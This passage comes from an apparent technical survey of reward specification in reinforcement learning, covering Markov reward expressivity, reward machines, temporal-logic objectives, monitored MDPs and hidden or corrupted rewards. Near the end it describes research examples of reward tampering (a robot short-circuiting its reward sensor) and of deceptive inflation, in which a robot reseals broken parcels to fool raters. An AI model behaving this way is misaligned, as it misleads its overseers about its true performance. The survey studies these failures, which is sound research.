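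Another experiment used a reward designed for a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with a total probability of 0.35. The task accepted two very cautious policies, under which an agent next to the fire moves in a safe direction and relies on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that were close to these but not always identical. A reward that looks natural can therefore lead to slightly different behaviour from what the designer intended. The speed of learning is less impressive, because the designed reward already contains a lot of information about the accepted policies.

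### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can express, without reference to any particular environment. They define a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to several finite histories, and a goal as a preference between lotteries. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the goal's owner always prefers the lottery that the first policy produces.

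A Markov reward provably exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the owner prefers one or is indifferent | Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Someone whose preferences go round in a circle |
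| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Someone who limits the expected amount of harm |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Someone who puts one aim absolutely before another |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's γ | Someone who judges a step by what came before it |

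With the first four axioms alone, each history has a utility, and one can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom makes it Markov. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, the utility then has the form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

The owner who wants a constant speed violates the fifth axiom. This owner has no preference between a slow and a fast leg from the bay when that leg is considered alone, but after a leg from the dock, prefers whichever speed matches it. Under the formula, adding the same first step to both options can weaken or remove a preference, but can't create one.

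In this theorem the discount factor may differ from step to step. A modeller who uses a single γ can express fewer goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already found that some preferences with the Markov property require a second signal, besides the reward, that multiplies everything that comes later.

Of the axioms, engineers seem most likely to reject independence. Suppose a firm wants its robot to deliver a parcel as fast as possible, with at most a 10% chance of breaking it. Option A has no risk and a speed of 1, while option B has a 20% risk and a speed of 3, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the robot goes out. B then has an overall risk of 10% and an average speed of 1.5, while A has no risk and an average speed of 0.5, so the firm prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one expected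 reward while keeping others above a limit. They show that such goals can also violate continuity.

They also discuss a variance-averse agent. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total reward minus four times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, so the score is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, the total is always 1, so the score is 1. No policy that ignores the first reward can achieve that score.

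Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state overcomes it. They are right about the best policy, because a Markov reward can make the opposite choice optimal if the state records the first reward. But the preference also violates independence, which adding memory to the state cannot fix. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0. If we mix each equally with a certain total of 0, the scores become −0.5 and 0, and the preference reverses. Mixing in this way can never reverse a ranking by expected total, so no reward can reproduce the whole ranking.

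The theorem establishes what conditions goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, but not whether all goals meet them. In response to evidence that people are irrational, Bowling and colleagues argue that people can express a goal rationally even if they pursue it badly. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that anyone who encodes a goal as a reward has to assume that all the values involved can be compared and measured on one scale, and that the axioms exclude goals for which this is false. They recommend that researchers be open to other ways of describing goals, not that they stop using rewards.

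### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine when a Markov reward can express three kinds of task that people often care about. For tasks with several rewards, a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if that function is a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

For example, suppose a robot can give all of its time to client 1, give all of it to client 2, or flip a coin to choose between them. The clients receive 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or an average of 5 each. An owner who wants to maximise the worse-off client's expected amount prefers the coin. But under any single reward function, the value of flipping the coin is the average of the other two options' values, so it can't be greater than both. Skalse and Abate prove similar results, apart from degenerate cases, for putting one reward strictly before another, for counting how many rewards reach a threshold,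 and for maximising one reward while keeping another at or above a threshold.

Skalse and Abate's result about risk concerns the total discounted reward of a trajectory. Economists can model a person who prefers a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000 by giving each additional dollar less weight than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order must have totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. None of the standard curves for risk aversion has this form, so under that condition a designer cannot write a new reward function whose total applies one of these curves to the original total.

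Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped MDP, where rewards stop at the leaves, a designer can transform the total reward in any way. A language model whose state is all the text so far has a tree-shaped graph. If the total depends only on the text, the designer can compute it at the end and give any function of it as a final reward. Skalse and Abate object that such a construction usually requires detailed knowledge of the environment and fails in a different one. That objection is weaker here because the text records how the agent reached its current state.

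They call their remaining class modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the task does, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task only appears modal. In the original parcel example, a robot that starts with an intact parcel can't return to its starting state once the parcel breaks, so a penalty for every step with a broken parcel might seem to express the task. If the firm then installs a machine that mends parcels, the robot can return after a breakage, but the penalty still applies.

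Skalse and Abate give a good reason for wanting such tasks despite this. A robot trained in a flawed simulation may be safer in the real world if it has learned to avoid states close to harmful ones, as well as the harmful states themselves. They also stress that a task can still be solvable when no Markov reward expresses it. Specialised algorithms exist for some tasks in each class. They leave open how much an owner would lose by approximating such a task with a Markov reward.

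One alternative is to use several rewards and require a minimum expected return on each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. The number of rewards needed is never more than the number of unacceptable policies.

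The method works for the robot with the crate. One reward is 1 for each slow leg from the dock and −1 for each slow leg from the bay, and the other is its negative. If the owner requires both totals to be at least −1, the first total must lie between −1 and 1. Always driving slowly gives a first total of 0.53 and always driving fast gives 0, so both policies pass. The mixed policies give 5.26 and −4.74, so both fail.

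But a robot that flips a coin before every leg also passes, with a total of 0.26, even though it changes speed about half the time. Adding more rewards can't exclude it. Its discounted visits are exactly halfway between those of the two constant-speed policies, so it meets every minimum that they both meet. Miura's general condition is that no unacceptable policy may have discounted visits that are a weighted average of those of the acceptable policies. Deterministic policies always satisfy this as long as their visits differ, but random ones may not.

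*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Subramani and colleagues, can help a modeller choose among these languages. It compares 17 formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves either that the first formalism can express every ranking of policies that the second can, or that the second can express a ranking that the first cannot.

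Ease of computation matters as well as expressive power. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that rewards have historically been used more for computational reasons than for their expressivity. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation, so many existing planning and learning algorithms can use them.

### Adding memory to the state

A simpler remedy for the owner who wants a constant speed is to let the reward depend on the speed of the previous leg. The usual tool is Icarte and colleagues' reward machine, a finite automaton that runs alongside the MDP. It has a small set of internal states, a rule for updating the internal state after each step, and a reward function for each internal state.

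Here the machine needs three internal states: "no leg yet", "last leg slow" and "last leg fast". It gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot drives at the same speed as on the previous leg. A robot that keeps to one speed gets no reward on its first leg and 1 on every later leg, for a discounted total of 9 when γ is 0.9. Any robot that ever changes speed gets a lower total, and one that changes on every leg gets no reward.

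Standard algorithms can handle this once the modeller pairs each state of the MDP with an internal state of the machine, because the reward is Markov again on these pairs. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this pairing preserves optimal policies. A learner can simulate the paired MDP without knowing the transition probabilities, by running the original environment and updating the machine.

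Bowling and colleagues point to a similar construction by Abel and others that resolves the original counterexample. These repairs replace the MDP with another one, so strictly speaking they don't refute the impossibility theorem. The robot's MDP had two states and now has five: the start, and each of the two positions paired with the speed of the leg just completed. Slow and fast legs from the dock now lead to different states instead of the same one.

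The repair therefore changes the abstraction by splitting a single state into "bay after slow" and "bay after fast". Merging them would still be model-irrelevant if the reward depended only on position and current speed, but not if it depended on the previous speed. A claim about most reward functions on the two original states doesn't automatically hold for the five, because both the set of reward functions and the graph have changed. Someone who fixes the states before knowing the task can't be sure that they record the history the reward depends on.

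Adding memory also increases the number of states. An MDP with 1,000 states and a machine with ten internal states can produce 10,000 pairs. Using the whole history would allow any reward that depends on what the agent has observed, but the agent would then have to learn despite the exponential growth in histories. A finite machine also can't count without limit, which it would need to do to check that the robot brings back exactly as many crates as it took out. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites several extensions of reward machines, including versions with counters and with a stack.

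### Tasks in temporal logic

A designer can write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of inventing rewards. LTL combines statements about single moments with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "always intact" is true of a run in which the parcel never breaks, and "eventually at the bay" is true of a run that reaches the bay at some point. The agent then tries to maximise the probability that the formula is true.

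These formulas are often closer than a reward to what people mean, but they can be fragile. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot wants the parcel never to break. The action "slow" breaks it with a small probability on each step, possibly zero. At the start, the robot can instead toss the parcel onto a shelf, which breaks it immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it safe forever.

If slow driving never breaks the parcel, it satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the shelf satisfies it with probability 0.5. If slow driving has any chance of breaking the parcel, it eventually will, so the shelf is better. The table compares these results with those for a reward of 1, discounted at γ = 0.9, for each step that begins with an intact parcel.

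| Chance of breakage per slow step | Never breaks: slow | Never breaks: shelf | Discounted value: slow | Discounted value: shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.9999 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.17 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.26 | 5.5 |

A one-in-a-million chance reverses the best policy for "always intact". It barely changes the discounted value, whose best policy reverses only when the chance reaches about 9%. Alur and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a tiny error in the transition probabilities can make the policy that looks optimal almost worthless for an "always" formula, whereas discounted rewards are robust to small errors. Long-run average reward per step has the same weakness as the formula.

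A learner never knows the probabilities exactly, so this fragility limits what it can guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider two environments that differ only in the effects of two actions. In one environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p on each attempt and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the other, the effects are swapped. Each action otherwise leaves the agent where it is. In both environments, repeating the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

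Until the agent leaves its starting state, it has no way to tell the environments apart and can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ at 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is a millionth. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't name any number of samples in advance that would be enough.

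Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL formula that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps. They prove that a learner can be guaranteed near-optimal performance from a number of samples fixed in advance only for the remaining formulas, such as "intact for the first 100 steps". Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower version for "always" formulas.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms in two environments, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. As p fell, all the algorithms needed far more samples to succeed reliably. This agrees with the theorem, though the theorem is about the worst case. An agent in a warehouse where every relevant event happens fairly often may learn such a task without difficulty, but its data alone can't prove that it has.

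Translating the formula into a reward doesn't avoid the problem. Alur and colleagues require a translation that works for any transition probabilities, since the designer has to choose the reward before learning them. They prove that no discounted reward works for "eventually reach the goal", even one that depends on the whole history, because discounting favours speed. Suppose one route reaches the goal on the next step with probability 0.9 but never reaches it if that step fails, while another succeeds with probability 0.01 on each step and can keep trying for ever. The slow route is certain to reach the goal eventually, but with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ at 0.9, the fast route is worth 0.81 and the slow one about 0.08.

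With long-run average reward, a reward machine can express both "eventually" and "always". For "eventually", it gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent has reached the goal. Alur and colleagues showed that such a machine cannot express "infinitely often" if it depends only on the formula and reads only whether the relevant statement is true at each step. They left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions could express it.

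*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that reward machines, which are reward functions with memory, can express a class of objectives that includes LTL. They preserve optimal policies under average reward and can read the full transition instead of just the labels. The paper also shows that no reward function without memory can express every such objective with long-run averaging, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. For instance, visiting a petrol station exactly once requires a record of whether the visit has happened. But the average-reward task is still fragile, so translating an objective into rewards gives no learning guarantee from a fixed number of samples.

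The remaining options are to assume more about the environment or to accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot knows that slow driving either never breaks the parcel or breaks it at least once in 1,000 steps on average. Then 4,603 slow steps without a breakage are strong evidence that it never does, because a robot with the higher rate would get that far at most 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that gives a guarantee when someone specifies the smallest transition probability in this way. They also cite one that reports the best bound it can reach within a time limit, although that bound may be worthless.

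Discounting is the other common compromise. Some methods reward progress on the formula and use a discount factor γ close to 1. Alur and colleagues explain that the result is optimal for the original formula once γ is close enough to 1, but that how close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. In the shelf example, if slow driving breaks the parcel once in 100 steps, the discounted reward favours the shelf when γ is 0.99, but if it breaks the parcel once in a million steps, γ has to be about 0.999999.

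Other researchers have proposed a discounted variant of LTL. The owner should check that any form of discounting matches the intention. With γ at 0.9 and a breakage rate of 0.01, the optimal robot drives slowly and breaks the parcel after 100 steps on average.

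## When the reward depends on what the agent cannot sense

A reward machine can keep track of anything the agent has observed, but nothing else. A hidden reward is one that depends on something the agent's observations do not determine. For example, the parcel robot's camera doesn't show the parcel, so the reward is hidden if the owner pays for an intact parcel. A designer who knows the environment can always write a hidden reward as a function of what the agent senses, though this requires a larger state. Even so, an agent that doesn't know the environment sometimes cannot learn to earn the reward.

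### Replacing the reward by its average

Let hₜ be the history up to step t, including the agent's actions, and let Rₜ be the hidden reward at that step. The substitute is the expected reward given the history, r̄(hₜ) = E[Rₜ | hₜ]. For any policy that chooses actions from the history alone,

E[r̄(hₜ)] = E[E[Rₜ | hₜ]] = E[Rₜ] for every t, and therefore

E[r̄(h₀) + γ r̄(h₁) + γ² r̄(h₂) + …] = E[R₀ + γ R₁ + γ² R₂ + …].

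Every policy the agent can follow therefore has the same value under both rewards. This requires r̄ to be the same function for every policy, which it is because the history already contains the actions, and the agent's reasons for choosing them reveal nothing more about the hidden part of the environment.

Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with an intact parcel, and γ is 0.9. After n fast moves the expected reward is 0.5ⁿ. If this expected reward replaces the actual one, always driving slowly is worth 10 and always driving fast about 1.82, the same as when the reward depends on the parcel itself.

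The state now has to include n as well as the position, which makes it equivalent to a belief state. n has no upper limit, but the modeller can stop counting at ten fast moves and treat the parcel as certainly broken from then on. 22 states are then enough, and no policy's value changes by more than 0.01. So if the deleted objection's claim about sensors was about expressing rewards, it holds only when someone has fixed the state in advance and made it too small.

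If the reward may depend on the action, the owner can instead use a simpler substitute in this example, a reward of 1 for every slow move. The camera image is then a sufficient state, and the best policy is still to drive slowly all the time. But this reward ranks some of the other policies wrongly. Driving fast once and then slowly for ever has a true value to the owner of 5.5, while driving slowly for ten steps and then fast for ever has a true value of 7.15. The substitute gives them values of 9 and 6.51, so training that stops short of the best policy may favour the worse of the two.

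The substitute fails completely when the best action depends on the history. Suppose the owner also gives a reward of 0.3 for each fast move. With a fresh parcel, driving slowly from then on is worth 10 and driving fast is worth 4.82. If the robot takes over a parcel that has already had two fast moves, the parcel is intact with probability 0.25, so driving slowly is worth 2.5 and driving fast is worth 3.45. No reward that depends only on the position and the action can favour slow driving for one parcel and fast driving for the other. Rewarding slow moves also assumes that speed breaks parcels. If the firm fits better padding, the robot will keep driving slowly unnecessarily.

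### Two warehouses that look the same

The designer in these calculations knew how often fast driving breaks a parcel. Suppose instead that the robot has to find this out, and that it could be in either of two warehouses. In one, the fast gear breaks an intact parcel with probability 0.5 and the slow gear is safe. In the other, the slow gear shakes the parcel and breaks it with probability 0.5, and the fast gear is safe. The camera images are the same in both warehouses, and the robot is never told its reward.

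Always driving slowly is worth 10 in one warehouse and 1.82 in the other, and always driving fast is worth 1.82 in the first and 10 in the second. If the warehouses are equally likely, the robot can do no better than choose one speed and keep to it, for an average of 5.91. A robot that knew which warehouse it was in would get 10. More experience wouldn't help, because the robot would make the same observations in either warehouse.

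An agent can learn without ever seeing its reward, as long as it senses feedback that depends on the reward. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* studies this setting, with recommendation systems as the main application. If the learner's candidate functions include the right ones, the paper's algorithms have sublinear regret, which means that their average shortfall per round, compared with the best policy, tends to zero.

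Partial monitoring is a theory of the cases between full feedback and none. In each round, the learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. The learner knows in advance the loss and signal for each combination, but during play it sees only the signal. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók and colleagues (2014) classified finite games of this kind by how fast the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

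| Class | Regret grows like | At a million rounds | What the signals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens, so the learner needs no signals |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | The learner can compare rival actions by using them |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Comparing some rivals requires signals from other, worse actions |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | No signals allow the learner to compare some of the rivals |

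The hard class includes games where the learner must give up reward to get information. Suppose each inspection reduces the learner's reward by 1 and shows which gear would have been better in that round. After n inspections, the learner's estimate of the difference between the gears has an error of about 1/√n, so acting on it for T rounds can lose about T/√n. The total loss, n + T/√n, is lowest when n is about (T/2)^(2/3), and this minimum grows like T^(2/3). If the learner could see its own reward without inspecting, the game would be in the easy class. If it could neither inspect nor see its reward, the game would be hopeless, like the two warehouses.

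The classification assumes that each round starts afresh. It doesn't cover tasks where a broken parcel stays broken, or where a robot must travel somewhere before it can find out how well it is doing.

### Monitored MDPs

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to tasks with states. The paper's example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. A monitored MDP consists of an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward at every step, but the monitor determines whether the agent receives it or gets a blank. The agent sees the states of both, so it knows, for instance, whether the owner is at home. It aims to maximise the total of the two rewards, including the environment rewards it never sees. The monitor's reward is often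 a penalty, such as one for bothering the owner.

An unobserved reward is different from a reward of zero. Spilling water on the floor is just as bad when the owner is out, but a robot that treats unobserved rewards as zeros would learn that those spills don't matter. Parisi and colleagues point out a problem with modelling the owner's complaint on coming home as a delayed reward: the water may dry first, or the robot may spill it only where the owner won't notice. In their model, the monitor's state has no effect on how good an action is, so the robot gains nothing by hiding a spill.

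In a monitored MDP, the reward is easy to express because it depends only on states and actions that the agent can see, but the agent doesn't know the reward function. The parcel robot has the further problem that it can't see the parcel. Parisi and colleagues note that a single model can combine both kinds of ignorance.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes unobservable rewards from sparse ones. A sparse reward is usually zero, but the agent always sees it. Many exploration methods, like R-Max, assume the best about whatever is unfamiliar. *Beyond Optimism* warns that when rewards are unobservable, this optimism can make the agent behave poorly without resolving its uncertainty.

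Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, sort these problems by whether the agent can identify a good policy. A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function consistent with everything the agent could ever observe, and unsolvable otherwise. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of these reward functions, as when the agent never sees any reward.

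*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a single reward that can never be observed makes the problem unsolvable. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a robot moves between dock and bay whatever it does, and never sees a reward that depends only on being at the bay, the problem is unsolvable under the stricter test, even though the robot doesn't need to know that reward to act optimally.

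For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be observed has its lowest possible value. In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach a result it will never see. It should take the gold, even though going left might lead to a more valuable treasure.

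Their algorithm estimates the rewards and transitions and plans with these estimates. It adds a bonus for whatever it has rarely tried, but treats any environment reward it has never observed as the lowest possible. This alone could stop it from looking for rewards that are observable but hard to observe, so it uses some episodes to try to observe the rewards it hasn't yet seen. With enough such episodes, it will very probably observe every reward that can be observed.

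They prove that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. Up to logarithmic factors, that number is proportional to

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where H is the greatest length of an episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows 5% of rewards instead of all of them, the bound is 20 times as large. In a simpler setting without states, they also prove that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

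One experiment uses a grid that contains gold worth 0.1, a treasure worth 1, and a snake that carries a penalty of 10. Some other squares carry the same penalty, but the agent never observes it. A button turns on a monitor that reveals the remaining rewards, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step it is on. Over 30 runs, the algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy, even when the monitor revealed only 5% of rewards while it was on. The best earlier method kept visiting the squares with invisible penalties. The new algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps when it started with knowledge of how the monitor worked.

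A pessimistic algorithm does well on this grid because the invisible rewards really are the worst possible. It would also have avoided those squares if they had held high rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier method would eventually converge if it started from pessimistic estimates. Their wider comparison is more convincing. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five, although they tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

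### Guessing the reward from similar situations

An agent can also assume that similar situations have similar rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet plant, and −0.2 for watering the floor. A neural network learned to predict rewards from the ones the robot had seen, and the robot used these predictions in place of the rewards.

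In the simplest version, the robot could ask to see its reward on any step, for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it learned to water the plants well and stopped asking. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zeros kept asking at every step. One that ignored steps with unseen rewards learned to ask only when watering a plant, so it also incurred unnecessary penalties.

In another version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations can't rule out that watering plants on the right is bad. The robot still learned to water the plants properly in both halves, because the network treated plants on the right like those on the left and they did have the same value.

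The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the right half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different to it. To measure such mistakes, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide the network's squared error where rewards are invisible by its squared error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and more than two billion with them, presumably because the network had almost no error on the left.

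As a remedy, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tended to disagree about unfamiliar plants, and the robot could use this disagreement as a warning. To get a cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy according to the five most pessimistic, or only the most pessimistic one.

They tested this method in a room with plants and cacti on the left, where the robot saw the rewards for watering both, and new kinds of plant on the right. A robot with one reward network watered one new kind about four times per episode, about as often as it watered the familiar plants. The estimate of four is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8. The cautious robots watered that kind about a fifth as often and the familiar plants slightly more. The cautious method depends on the networks disagreeing, so it gives no warning if they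 all make the same wrong guess.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what kind of hidden reward an agent could learn to obtain. One example is a woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She will probably never see the result she cares about, but other people can measure it.

Kosoy also replaces the reward with its average under the agent's uncertainty about the environment. This preserves the value of every policy but not its regret. In her example, which resembles the two warehouses, one action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't find out which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, the averaged reward is always one half. With γ at 0.9, every policy is then worth 5, so no policy appears to have any regret. But an agent that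 knew the environment would earn 9.5. Studying learning therefore requires keeping the original reward.

Her solution is to attach rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. It resembles the predictive state representations used for Markov states, but it covers the whole future. If two situations have the same instrumental state, no experiment can distinguish them.

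An instrumental reward function must be continuous and affine. Continuity means roughly that observations in the very distant future have little influence on the reward. "Affine" means that an even mixture of two instrumental states has a reward halfway between theirs. The affine requirement is reasonable because the agent can't distinguish such a mixture from a coin flip between the two states.

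Kosoy proves that these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment consists of a policy that always stops eventually and a bounded score for each possible record of what happened. Its estimate is unbiased if the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

Suppose the parcel robot can also shake its parcel without harming it. A broken parcel rattles with probability 0.8 and an intact one with probability 0.1. If the robot scores silence as 8/7 and a rattle as −2/7, the average score is

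0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 for an intact parcel, and

0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0 for a broken one.

The owner's wish for intact parcels is now an instrumental reward, even though the robot can misjudge a parcel from a single shake. If the robot has only the camera, intact and broken parcels at the same position share one instrumental state, so no instrumental reward can favour one over the other.

The experiment may interfere with the task. Kosoy imagines an agent that uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look sometimes to learn what the levers do, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

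Kosoy also derives a limit on regret, for agents that see a label for every state but don't initially know what the labels mean. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times the cube root of

(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)).

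Here t is the longest expected duration of the reward experiment, and τ is an upper bound on the total reward the agent can lose by starting from a bad state. D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions.

If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the length of the task, T, the regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so the total regret grows like T^(2/3). This is also the rate for the hard class of problems in partial monitoring. The reason is similar, since the agent here has to interrupt its work to measure the reward.

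The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* works in episodes. In each one, it picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then runs the reward experiment. The guarantee assumes that no mistake is irreversible, so it doesn't cover a parcel that stays broken. It also doesn't cover partly hidden states, which Kosoy left for later work. She reports no simulations.

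An instrumental reward may not reflect what happens after the agent is destroyed. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone by blocking a bullet, but would be destroyed in the process. If the robot receives the same "dead" signal forever afterwards, whether or not the person lives, both outcomes are the same instrumental state and so have the same reward. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser could guide the agent in such cases, but she doesn't prove that this works.

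### Rewards that are sometimes wrong

A monitor in the work above shows either the true reward or nothing. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider rewards that can be false. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their model adds a corruption function to an MDP, which maps each state and true reward to the reward the agent observes.

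They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can guarantee regret below half the worst possible level. One can see why by pairing each world with its mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and replace every true reward r by 1 − r. Then change the corruption function so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, but the best policy in one is the worst in the other. Let G be the agent's expected total true reward in the original world, and let G_max and G_min be the highest and lowest that any policy could get there. The agent's regrets in the two worlds are

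G_max − G and G − G_min.

These add up to G_max − G_min, so at least one is half of that or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between best and worst proves the theorem.

The theorem depends on allowing every corruption function, which leaves the observed reward with no connection to the true one. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions. One is that the designers know that some states are safe, meaning that the observed reward there is the true one, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Another is that the agent can reach every state and stay wherever it likes, and that many states have high true rewards.

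Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which, even under these assumptions, an ordinary learner's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/|S|, or 0.96 with 25 states. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Both agents can learn about a state's reward only from that state, so they have no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state.

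Feedback about other states can solve this problem. Suppose there are two rooms, and at most one of them produces false reports. In both rooms the agent hears that room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1. These reports must be true, because if either were false, both rooms would be producing false reports. An ordinary learner would hear about each room only in that room, so the same values could mean that both rooms are worth 0, that both are worth 1, or that the reports are right.

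Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that an agent's average regret tends to zero if it can get from any state to any other and can learn each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven sources are enough, since at most three can be wrong and the other four form a majority. A person in the laboratory who carefully evaluates situations that occurred elsewhere could meet the second condition, and so could stories that the agent hears in many places. Learning from a person's actions may fail, because they mainly give information about states close to the current one.

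The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report is about. This fits a faulty sensor in one room better than a supervisor who misjudges showers wherever the robot asks. Such a supervisor would make the same mistake in all seven reports, so the vote wouldn't correct it.

When such feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. They tested this on a grid where the goal squares had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning's average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, the random method had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. The method requires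 many more good states than corrupt ones.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

People who rate an agent's behaviour may also be unable to sense what the reward depends on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies training on human feedback when the raters see only part of what the agent did. In its model, a rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the agent by its expected performance under that belief. This resembles the expected-reward substitute, except that the substitute accounts for the agent's own actions. A rater may not see those actions, so the agent can make its performance look better or worse without changing it.

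Suppose a firm's raters judge deliveries from a photograph of the closed box. An intact parcel is worth 1 and a broken one 0.

| What the robot does | True average score | Raters' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drives slowly and delivers the box as it is | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Drives fast, breaks half the parcels, and reseals every box neatly | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Drives slowly, then spends time worth 0.1 on showing the contents | 0.9 | 0.9 |

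Training on the raters' estimates favours the robot that reseals the boxes. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the robot scores better by making raters overestimate its performance more. The robot that shows the contents demonstrates overjustification, in which an agent gives up some true performance to stop raters underestimating it.

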